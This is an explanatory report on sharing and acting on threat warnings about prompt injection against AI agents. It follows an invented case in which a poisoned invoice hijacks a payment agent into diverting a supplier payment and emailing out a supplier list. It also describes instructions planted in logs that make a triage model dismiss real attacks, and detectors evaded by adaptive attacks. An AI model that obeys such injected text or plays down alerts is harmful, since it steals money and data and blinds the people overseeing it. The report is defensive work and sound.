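The manufacturer now has a record of the poisoned invoice that it is willing to share. It could send the record to a sharing centre for its industry, directly to other companies' software, or to the publisher of a public feed.

### Sharing centres, peer exchange and public feeds

In the United States, a sharing centre is usually called an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. Its analysts can check a member's report and remove the sender's name before they warn the others. This takes time, and companies outside the group don't receive the warning. Jesus, Bains and Chang found in *Sharing Is Caring* that most threat intelligence stays inside closed groups like this. Commercial firms sell it to customers, some industries, such as banking, have invitation-only networks, and governments run platforms with restricted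 membership.

In peer exchange, organisations send warnings to each other without going through analysts. MISP is an open-source threat intelligence platform that each organisation can run on its own server. When someone publishes a record, the server can automatically copy it to connected servers, and the sender chooses how far it may be shared. TAXII is a standard for moving STIX records between systems. The recipient's software periodically checks a server for records added since its last request. Either can deliver a warning within minutes, but neither checks whether the warning is correct.

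A public feed reaches anyone who subscribes, including attackers. The delays in this table are rough judgements.

| | Sharing centre | MISP or TAXII between partners | Signed public feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Members | Partners the sender chooses | Anyone |
| Who checks a warning | The centre's analysts | Each recipient | The publisher |
| Delay after a report | Hours or days | Minutes | Until the publisher signs the next release |
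| Best suited to | An account of how the attack worked | The attacker's bank account and email address | Rules that detect the wording |

The manufacturer could reasonably use more than one. The bank account details are worth sending to partners at once, because the attacker may use the account against them the same day.

### How a signed feed works

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a signed feed for prompt-shield, an open-source program that detects injections. One named publisher prepares each release and signs it with a private key on a computer that never connects to the network. The publisher then uploads the release to ordinary download servers. Subscribers' software comes with the matching public key (the pinned trust anchor) built in and rejects any release whose signature doesn't match.

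Someone who breaks into the download servers therefore can't add a false rule or alter a real one, although they could still withhold new releases. Keeping the key offline slows urgent warnings, because a person has to sign each one by hand. Replacing the key takes even longer, because the publisher ships the new public key in the next version of the software. If a thief steals the old private key, subscribers remain exposed until they upgrade.

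Language-model security has at least one other feed of this kind, although Munirathinam called this one the only known example in July 2026. *Sigstore for AI Threats* (2026) describes the feed from Raucle, another open-source project. Raucle signs each indicator as well as the whole feed, so a subscriber can verify part of a feed without the rest. Anyone can publish a feed in the same format, and subscribers pin one key for each publisher they trust. A publisher can withdraw only its own indicators, so an attacker who takes over one feed cannot delete warnings from another publisher's feed.

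Raucle's first feed had only twelve indicators, most of them patterns for well-known phrasings such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. It has no public log of past releases, so a publisher could remove an indicator without subscribers being able to prove it. CraftedSignal's *Prompt-Injection* (2026) is also a public feed, but its newest entry in April was about a flaw in a particular product, so it was more like a CVE entry than a description of a technique.

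A signature proves who published a rule but doesn't show that the rule works. Prompt-shield's patterns caught about 92% of benchmark attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections without such wording. Attackers can also study a public detector. When Munirathinam tested one of prompt-shield's newer detectors against attacks written with knowledge of how it scores text, the number it caught fell from 19 out of 20 to none.

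### What exists now

Several recent initiatives sound as if they would accept the manufacturer's record, but few would do so today.

| Initiative | Latest known state | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt-shield and Raucle feeds | Running | Patterns found in injections |
| PromptIntel | Running | Hostile prompts |
| MISP, AlienVault and similar platforms | Running | Any indicator that a member enters |
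| Gold Eagle | Launched in July 2026 | Software vulnerabilities found with AI |
| MITRE's AI incident sharing | Announced in October 2024 | Attacks on AI systems and other AI incidents |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Draft proposal, August 2026 | Incidents and near misses involving AI agents |
| US AI sharing centre (AI-ISAC) | Under discussion, February 2026 | Threats to AI security |
| Five Eyes guidance | Published in May 2026 | Advice to share more, with no channel for doing so |

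The White House set up Gold Eagle so that AI companies, cybersecurity firms and operators of critical infrastructure don't duplicate work as AI models find more software flaws. Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* reports that government and industry engineers will check, rank and fix the flaws together. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that companies should keep reporting active incidents through existing channels. Gold Eagle might handle a product flaw like EchoLeak if an AI model found it, but not a poisoned invoice that exploits no particular product.

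SAFE suits the invoice case better. Its sponsor, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a confidential way to learn from failures, modelled on NASA's reporting system for aviation safety. Members would report cases in which an agent gets into someone else's system without authorisation or exposes confidential information, along with some near misses. They would also preserve the agent's prompts, tool calls and permissions as evidence. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that near misses would be the most valuable part, because an agent that tries something forbidden and fails never makes the news. The manufacturer's blocked email was a near miss of this kind.

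But SAFE's proposed timetable is too slow for urgent warnings. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and SAFE itself within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an account of the repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible data exposure. A company that the attacker targets next might learn nothing until the public report. The draft does allow SAFE to publish detection rules, which could reach such companies sooner if published promptly.

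The US government proposed an AI information-sharing centre in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. In February 2026 an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called the work a continuing policy discussion and knew of no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency had no visible role in a new White House AI task force announced in October. IT-ISAC, an existing centre for technology companies, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the current centres should do the job. Using them makes sense for the invoice attack, since a manufacturers' centre already includes many of the likely victims. It would help less with attacks on a widely used model, where the AI developer needs to be warned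 first.

MITRE announced in 2024 that its effort had started with 16 collaborators, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the financial industry's sharing centre. In later guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies still found the available intelligence inadequate. They note that existing catalogues focus on flaws in language models, while industry reports focus on misuse of AI platforms, so both may miss attacks specific to agents. The agencies want companies to compile threat information with the major AI developers and governments, and to agree on common names for attacks across industries.

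### Why companies hold back

Sharing a warning takes the sender's time and mostly benefits others. Someone at the manufacturer has to remove the supplier's details from the record and get a lawyer to approve it, while a company that only reads warnings does almost no work. Jesus and colleagues found that some companies share only if others do, which can leave everyone waiting for someone else to start.

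Concern for reputation also discourages sharing. When an organisation warns others about an attack that succeeded, customers and competitors learn that its defences failed, and the warning may attract a regulator's attention. The same review found that companies readily share simple indicators, such as malware hashes, but are more reluctant to share details of how they defend themselves. But those details are more useful against injections. A hash of the invoice is almost useless, while the most useful part of the record is the description of the tool calls, which reveals what the agent can do and where the policy stopped it.

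Companies also worry about exposing customer data, perhaps more than they should. Jesus and colleagues examined about a million records that organisations had shared publicly through MISP between 2014 and 2022, and found that only about 0.1% of the information was potentially confidential. This is reassuring for addresses and hashes, but less so for injections, because the evidence is often an entire email or invoice and companies would have kept their most sensitive records out of a public collection.

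Anonymous reporting would help protect the reputations of organisations that report attacks, but it makes false reports easier. A competitor could falsely report a supplier's bank account as an attacker's, and every subscriber that blocked the account would stop paying the supplier. A sharing centre can reduce this risk by knowing who sent each report without telling its members. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on a literature review and nine case studies from safety-critical industries, and its framework treats anonymity as one of seven design choices.

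Checks on submissions can block useful warnings as well as false ones. In *Helping Hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues studied a volunteer coalition of more than 4,000 people who shared domains used in attacks related to COVID-19. The coalition accepted a domain only if enough existing security products had already flagged it. This rule kept false alarms low but excluded many of the members' own discoveries, which were the main reason for the coalition.

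### Legal protection in the United States and Europe

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share threat indicators and defensive measures under its rules, and from antitrust claims when they cooperate on cybersecurity. Before sharing, they must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act's definition of an indicator includes methods of getting a legitimate user to unwittingly defeat a security control. A prompt injection does something very similar to an agent, but the definition predates agents, so a company would probably rely on its broader wording about ways to exploit a vulnerability.

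The Act was due to expire in September 2025, but Congress has passed short extensions. The current one ends on 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

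On 3 December the Senate's majority leader began preparing a vote on a package that may include the defence bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Government funding and the Act expire on the same day, so another short extension is also possible. If the Act lapses, information that companies shared before then stays protected, but their lawyers would have reason to delay new warnings.

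Newer US channels offer less legal protection. SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details. An Nvidia executive told Axios in August that there had been very little pushback, but no one had yet had to disclose anything. The government's revived forum for critical infrastructure also lacks the liability protection its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

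EU law allows companies to share threat intelligence but does not offer them American-style immunity for doing so. The NIS2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires member states to let companies voluntarily exchange information on indicators, techniques and near misses. DORA, a regulation for the financial sector, similarly allows banks and insurers to share information. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data. This helps a company justify sharing an attacker's email address, but the company may share only what is necessary.

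NIS2 also requires the companies it covers, including many medium-sized and large manufacturers, to report significant incidents to the authorities. They must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The invoice attack caused no loss, so it probably wouldn't count as significant, and reporting it would be voluntary. A voluntary report can't create new obligations for the manufacturer under the directive, but the directive doesn't guarantee that other companies will hear about the attack.

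### A simple model of the time saved

Suppose an attacker sends the same poisoned invoice to 100 firms, one at a time, at an average of 3.3 a day, so each firm receives one about once a month. Each firm has a 20% chance of detecting the attack, and the first to detect it warns the others, who can then stop every later copy. These numbers are invented to show how the attack rate, detection and warnings interact.

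```
λ = 3.3    attacks a day across all 100 firms
p = 0.2    chance that a firm detects an attack
d          days from the first detection until the warning arrives

Missed before the first detection, on average:
    (1 − p) / p = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

Attacks that arrive during the delay:
    λ × d
    one hour:   3.3 / 24 ≈ 0.14
    14 days:    3.3 × 14 ≈ 46

Missed in total, since firms detect some attacks during the delay:
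    (1 − p) / p + (1 − p) × λ × d
```

Almost all the harm happens before anyone notices the attack if the firms share within an hour, but nearly all of it happens after someone notices it if they take two weeks. For firms that already share within an hour, sharing instantly would prevent only about a tenth of one missed attack. The next table compares doubling the detection rate with removing the delay.

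| Current delay | Attacks missed now | With detection at 40% | With instant sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 4.1 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| One day | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Four days | 14.6 | 9.4 | 4.0 |
| 14 days | 41.0 | 29.2 | 4.0 |

The firms gain more from better detection when the delay is under about 30 hours, and more from faster sharing when it is longer. The delay is much longer in a scheme that takes four business days to receive a report.

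The detection rate could be higher than 20%. Munirathinam tested most of prompt-shield's detectors together on 50 machine-written business documents. They caught 22 of 30 hidden injections and wrongly flagged 2 of 20 clean documents. If every firm did that well, they would miss on average fewer than one attack before the first detection. But many firms run no detector, and the test documents came from templates, not from attackers trying to get past the software.

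The model also assumes that attacks arrive at a steady pace. An attacker who emails all 100 firms within ten minutes leaves no time for a warning, even through a fast channel. A firm can recover some of that time by delaying payments. If the manufacturer holds each payment for a day, a warning that arrives 20 hours after the invoice can still stop the payment, but it can't recover any data the agent has already sent out.

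The most doubtful assumption is that a warning stops every later copy. Over 30 days the attacker sends 99 invoices, and without sharing the firms miss about 79. If a warning that arrives after one hour stops only half of the later attacks, perhaps because the attacker rewords the text or some firms don't subscribe, they still miss about 42, roughly as many as if they had waited two weeks for a warning that stopped them all. If the warning stops one attack in ten, they miss about 72. The manufacturer should therefore send the attacker's email address at once, but it is worth taking a few more days to describe the tool calls well.

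### What studies of ordinary threat feeds found

Conventional threat feeds overlap little and miss much of the activity they could warn about. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of malware hashes. Most addresses appeared in only one feed, and even feeds with relatively high overlap often shared only about 10% of their entries. When checked against an independent record of machines scanning the internet for weaknesses, most feeds listed fewer than 2% of those machines. Coverage reached only about 10% for the most active scanners.

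Paid feeds can also have gaps and delays. In *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues compared two leading commercial providers. For 22 attacker groups that both claimed to track, on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators overlapped. When both listed the same indicator, one listed it about a month after the other on average. At the rate assumed in the model, another 99 invoices would arrive in that month.

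The low overlap between commercial providers may be partly because each sees different attacks, in which case a company can combine several feeds. But the scanning data suggest that ordinary feeds also miss most of what is there. The volunteer coalition gives some support to the first explanation. Existing abuse-detection systems had already flagged only about a quarter of the domains on its list that related to COVID-19, compared with 58% of the whole list. A group that concentrates on one kind of attack can add something new, which is a reason for companies that run payment agents to have their own exchange rather than a general feed.

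Prompt-injection feeds could work better or worse than lists of IP addresses, depending on what they share. Sharing one bank account number could protect many companies, because an attacker can rent thousands of addresses for scanning but needs a bank account to collect stolen payments. Rules that match the injected text would probably go out of date faster than a list of addresses.

No published study appears to have measured how many injections a shared warning prevents or how much time it saves. Munirathinam tested prompt-shield's detectors but not its feed, and Gill and colleagues tested whether BinaryShield's fingerprints match reworded prompts, but not whether a match leads anyone to stop an attack sooner. An exchange could easily collect the evidence by recording when the first member detected each attack, when the warning went out, and when another member first used it to block an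 attack. For a stronger test, the exchange could send some warnings to a random half of its members a few days early and compare the two halves' losses, but members would have to agree in advance that half of them would wait.

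## From a shared indicator to an automatic response

In the invented case, the manufacturer sends its partners the attacker's email address and bank account number on Tuesday 1 December. One partner is a building-supplies distributor whose own invoice agent can change a supplier's account number without asking anyone. On Monday afternoon, that agent read a similar invoice and followed the instructions in it, which the distributor's staff don't yet know. The payment will go out with the weekly batch at noon on Wednesday.

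Larger companies usually handle warnings with two kinds of software, which the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines. A SIEM (security information and event management) platform collects logs from across the company and searches them for signs of attack. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform carries out prepared responses, called playbooks, when a particular event occurs. Because a badly configured SOAR platform can mistake ordinary work for an attack and shut it down, the directorate considers SOAR unsuitable for most companies that lack an experienced security team or an established SIEM, both of which the distributor has.

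### Checking a warning and searching old logs

The distributor's server collects the record at 10:03. Software verifies the signature, confirms that the manufacturer is on the distributor's list of accepted senders, and checks that the entries haven't expired. It also checks the format of each field, for example that an email address field contains one email address and nothing else.

*Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) describes a series of automatic tests for the next stage. The software first discards entries that the company's own rules identify as false positives or that its controls already block. It compares the rest with an allow list of sites, addresses and files that the company depends on, and sends any match to an analyst. It then checks whether anyone in the company has ever used the address or file. If nobody has, the software blocks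 it immediately. Otherwise, it checks logs, reputation services and company policy, then either blocks the entry or passes it to an analyst.

Frick calls such a block "low-regret" because it is very unlikely to disrupt work even if the warning is wrong. In earlier pilots, up to 99% of incoming entries, excluding false positives, met this standard. In a companion paper, *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage* (2021), he argues that attackers have often stopped using an address by the time there is proof against it. A sharing centre can do some of the checks for its members, such as looking up when a domain was registered, and attach the results to the warning.

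The distributor's search finds the attacker's bank account in one supplier's record and an email that the agent sent to the attacker's address on Monday at 16:12. Frick's procedure wouldn't block the account or the address immediately, because the company has used both before. This caution makes sense for a website, where past use usually means that staff need it, but here the past use is evidence of the theft. The software can partly distinguish the two situations by checking who added the account number to the record and when. A number that the agent added yesterday should get less protection than one that has received payments for three years.

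The search works only if the logs still exist. As a starting point, the Australian Signals Directorate suggests at least a year for logs of administrative and security events, and 90 days for logs that only provide context. The distributor should keep logs of its agent's tool calls for at least a year, since a description of an attack's tool calls may stay useful for years.

An empty result can also mislead. The directorate warns that a failed query often returns no report, which staff may take to mean there is nothing to report. The result may also be empty because some machines are not sending logs. Before trusting an empty result, the distributor can put a harmless test entry in each log and check that the search finds it.

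### Testing a detection rule on past invoices

On Friday the manufacturer sends the rest of its record, which contains the NOVA rule for the invoice's wording and the description of the tool calls. A rule about wording can match genuine documents, so the distributor first tests the rule on the 2,000 invoices it received in the past three months. Suppose the rule flags Monday's poisoned invoice and 20 genuine ones, most of which announce a new bank account.

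That is a false-alarm rate of 1%, or about one false alarm every three working days. The distributor can accept this if a clerk looks at each flagged invoice, but not if the software rejects flagged invoices automatically. Even a rule that flagged none of 2,000 genuine invoices could have an actual false-alarm rate of about 0.15%.

The sender's own tests can't replace this one. Munirathinam found that one prompt-shield detector added no false positives on 56 harmless samples from one collection but raised the false-positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on 339 harmless samples from another.

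Testing the rule on past invoices reveals little about missed attacks, because the archive contains only one known attack. Staff can write a few dozen reworded versions of the injection and see how many the rule catches. To search the agent's log for the described tool calls, they also have to translate the description into the names of their own tools.

### Choosing an action

AEGIS, the monitoring system described earlier, bases its response on how seriously an agent has broken its limits. Responses to a shared warning need a different scale, because the attack may never have reached the company receiving the warning. The table below sets out one possible policy for the distributor.

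| Action | Confidence needed | Cost if the warning is wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log matches only | Any valid record from an accepted sender | Almost none | Software |
| Require approval for certain tools | One accepted sender reports an attack that uses those tools | A few minutes of a clerk's time for each call | Software, for up to a day; then a person |
| Block a destination | The sender's confidence is at least 90%, and nobody in the company uses the destination | A genuine message or payment fails | Software; a person if the destination is in use |
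| Revoke a token | The agent's current session matches the warning | One task stops, and staff must finish or restart it | Software, for that session only |
| Suspend the agent | Two separate signs show that the agent followed the attacker's instructions | All invoices wait | A person on call |

A simple calculation with invented costs shows why the required confidence varies so much. The loss is the €8,400 payment from the earlier example.

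```
p    probability that the action stops a real theft
L    loss if the theft succeeds: €8,400
C    cost of the action if there is no theft

Act if   p × L > (1 − p) × C,   which means   p > C / (C + L)

Ask a clerk about one account change:   C = €5        p > 0.06%
Hold one payment for a day:             C = €20       p > 0.24%
Suspend the agent for a day:            C = €2,000    p > 19%
```

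A vague warning from one company can easily justify asking a clerk, but it rarely raises the estimated probability of theft to the 19% needed to justify suspending the agent. That threshold falls if more money is at risk. If a hijacked agent could divert €100,000 before anyone noticed, suspending it would be worthwhile at a probability of about 2%.

Software can automatically tighten an agent's permissions earlier than it can block destinations or shut the agent down, partly because mistaken restrictions are easier to notice and reverse. If the software wrongly holds a payment, it appears in a clerk's queue, where the clerk can release it. If the software wrongly blocks an email, the distributor may not find out until the recipient complains. A shutdown is easy to notice, but it also stops work unrelated to the warning, and restarting the agent doesn't clear the backlog.

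Tightening also can't give an attacker new permissions. The distributor can therefore treat shared warnings as Progent treats policy updates, letting them restrict its agent automatically but never loosen its policy.

To avoid approval fatigue, the temporary approvals should cover only the tools that the attack uses and end after a day unless someone extends them.

### The distributor's response hour by hour

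| Time | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:12 | The agent changes the supplier's account number and emails out the supplier list | The hijacked agent |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The manufacturer publishes the attacker's email address and bank account | The manufacturer |
| 10:03 | The distributor collects and checks the record | Software |
| 10:04 | Changes to account numbers now need approval | Software |
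| 10:06 | The log search finds the email and the altered supplier record | Software |
| 10:07 | Payments to the account go on hold, the agent can no longer email the attacker's address, and the security officer gets an alert | Software |
| 10:25 | The officer suspends the agent | A person |
| 10:50 | A clerk phones the supplier on an older number and learns that it hasn't changed banks | A person |
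| 11:30 | Staff restore the account number and cancel the payment | People |
| 14:00 | The agent restarts, and changes to account numbers permanently need approval | People |
| Friday | Staff test the wording rule and the description of the tool calls | People and software |

These times are also invented, but they show where automation matters. The payment wasn't due to go out until noon on Wednesday, so the distributor would have saved the money even if a person had taken three hours over each decision. If the distributor sent payments every hour, the automatic hold at 10:07 might have been the only step early enough to stop this one. Nothing could recover the supplier list, which had left almost 18 hours before the warning. Revoking the token from Monday's session would also have achieved nothing if the token had already expired.

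The distributor should tell the manufacturer that it found the same attack. Other recipients then have a second report of the bank account and can block it with more confidence.

### Watching a rule and removing it

After the Friday test, the distributor runs the wording rule for a week in log-only mode and then lets it send invoices to the clerk. The software records how many items each rule held and how many of those the clerk released. If the clerk releases 20 in a row, someone should narrow the rule. The software shouldn't switch the rule off automatically, because an attacker could then disable it by sending harmless invoices that match it.

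Frick reports that organisations used analysts' time more efficiently by reviewing how automatic blocks performed than by reviewing every entry before blocking it. The payment agent can block email addresses in the same way, but a person should still decide whether to release a held payment.

The expiry dates in the manufacturer's record can take effect automatically because people chose them in advance. Shortly before each date, the software can check for recent matches and prompt staff to decide whether to extend the rule. The tool-call rule has no end date, so it needs occasional review. The Australian Signals Directorate advises companies to retire obsolete rules and test new ones as their systems and the threats to them change.

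Sometimes the sender withdraws an entry early, perhaps because the manufacturer mistyped a digit of the account number. The distributor then has to undo everything it did because of that entry, including any holds on payments. This is easy if the software attached the entry's identifier to each change. Otherwise, staff have to work out later which changes came from the entry, which is hard. But if another sender independently reported the same account, the hold should stay.

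### False entries and hostile text in a feed

Outsiders can write the text in a threat feed, and a feed about prompt injection is especially likely to contain hostile instructions. If the manufacturer's record includes the injected text and the distributor has a language model summarise new warnings, that model will read the attacker's instructions. A NOVA rule can also contain a question for a model to answer, which in effect lets an outsider write part of the distributor's prompt.

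The software should therefore act automatically only on fields with a fixed format, such as the bank account, the dates and the confidence score. People can read the rest, or a model with no tools can summarise it for them. A person should also read any rule that contains a question for a model before the software runs it.

A false entry can do harm even if it contains no prompt injection. The dishonest competitor in the earlier example could report a genuine supplier's bank account as an attacker's. Frick's tests catch many honest mistakes, such as an entry that names a popular search engine, but someone who lies deliberately can choose a target that passes them. The distributor has no record of a new supplier's account, so the test for past use would treat blocking it as safe, and the supplier's first payment would fail. The distributor should therefore hold payments to listed accounts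 for a clerk to check instead of rejecting them.

Requiring two independent sources before a restriction becomes long-lasting would also help. MISP servers copy records to one another, so the same report may appear on five servers. The software should identify the original reporter of each record and count each reporter only once.

The distributor can also limit how much one sender can change. If a feed suddenly lists 30 accounts belonging to the distributor's suppliers, the software should stop applying new entries from that feed and ask a person to review them. Without this limit, someone who stole a sender's signing key could stop most of the distributor's payments in a few minutes.

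### Injection of the model that reads the alerts

Many companies now use a language model to sort security alerts, and the logs it reads contain text from attackers. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) found that instructions planted in logs can make such a model dismiss or play down a real attack. The study tested only gpt-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, so current models may resist these instructions much better.

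One safeguard is to give the model a fixed set of answers, such as "urgent", "review" and "routine", so that it can't write something unexpected. In the tests, combining this with clear marking of the untrusted fields reduced the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. The remaining attacks succeeded because the model could still choose the wrong answer from the set.

The distributor can limit the harm from a wrong answer by letting the model raise an alert's priority but not lower it below a level set by ordinary code. If code finds the attacker's account number in a supplier's record, the alert stays urgent even if the model classifies it as "routine". Pandey and Bhujang similarly recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind any judgement that an event is harmless. They would let the model recommend doing nothing only when software can check the evidence.

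The model should also select actions from a list instead of writing commands. If it flags an agent's session as possibly hijacked, it selects "suspend session", and ordinary code fills in the session number from the alert. The model then can't name a different agent or add a second command, whatever the logs contain.

The triage model should be able to read logs, but only the software that acts on its answers should have the credentials to revoke tokens or change policies. An injection that takes control of the model could then hide an attack or raise false alarms, but couldn't directly disable the distributor's defences.

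According to Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning*, the May guidance from the six agencies recommends checking agents' outputs against independent sources or other agents. Using ordinary code to compare account numbers is a better check than using another model, because the text that misled the first model may also mislead the second.

### What Anthropic and the Australian government advise

Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends that a model investigate every alert before a person sees it, with read-only access to the logs. To introduce this safely, a company starts with one rule that produces many false alarms and compares the model's verdicts with a human reviewer's for two weeks. If they agree often enough, the company moves on to the next rule. This tests the model well on ordinary alerts, but two weeks of normal traffic may contain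 no logs with prompt injections, so staff should add some.

The same guidance says that models can now run the whole cycle of reading threat intelligence, writing detection rules, searching for matches and adjusting the rules. That would greatly reduce the work on Friday's rule, but it would also let text from a feed influence the company's defences. The distributor could let a model draft rules and run them in log-only mode, and have a person approve any rule that affects payments.

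In May, Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announced a longer guide, with a part on "Agentic SOAR", which means using agents to run security operations. The newsletter Resilient Cyber summarises the principle as automating "the bookkeeping around incidents, not the decisions". Models collect evidence, follow several lines of investigation and draft the report, while people decide on containment and what to tell customers.

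Yet the guide also recommends automated responses, including ending sessions and revoking credentials, at its Enterprise tier. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* describes this tier, the middle of three, as the one most organisations should aim for. Ending a session is a containment decision, so the two recommendations seem to conflict, but they are compatible if people approve the playbook in advance and the software only carries it out. Anthropic's April guidance suggests a similar approach, since it advises companies to decide beforehand who can authorise emergency containment and how quickly.

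The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave similar advice on 24 July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. It says agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, but advises companies to begin with lower-risk uses and give agents more autonomy only as evidence of their reliability grows. It recommends that people approve high-impact actions and that companies be able to halt an agent and, where necessary, reverse its actions. The agency doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or which defensive actions count as high-impact, so each company has to write its own version of the action table.

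### Measured response times

The best figures come from a one-year US pilot in which four states, an Arizona county and a sharing centre for local governments exchanged warnings about conventional attacks. CISA's *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response* reports that the average time from first identifying an indicator to blocking it fell from three days to about three minutes. One state blocked 270,000 attacks on the day their source was first observed, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial*. The announcement doesn't include how many would have succeeded without the block.

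Johns Hopkins APL reports that response time fell from 11 hours to 10 minutes in other work with the same framework, and that some pre-approved responses took one second. In a pilot with three financial institutions, IACD (2018) found that a required manual review added about three hours on average. The security company Elastic says its own team's agents now investigate an alert in under three minutes, compared with 30 minutes by hand, but these times don't include the response.

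The earlier model assumed 3.3 attacks a day across 100 firms and a 20% chance of detecting each one. At those rates, the firms would miss about eight attacks during a three-day delay, about a third of one attack during a three-hour review, and almost none in three minutes. When attacks arrive slowly, a company can have a person check a warning, as long as the person does so the same day.

None of these sources gives a false-block rate. CISA describes the pilot's feed as nearly certain not to disrupt operations, but that was the standard for including an entry, not a measured result. There also seem to be no published response times or false-block rates for warnings about prompt injection, or for automatic restrictions on AI agents. The distributor could easily calculate both, since its software already logs when each warning arrived, when each restriction took effect, and which held payments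 the clerk later released as genuine.
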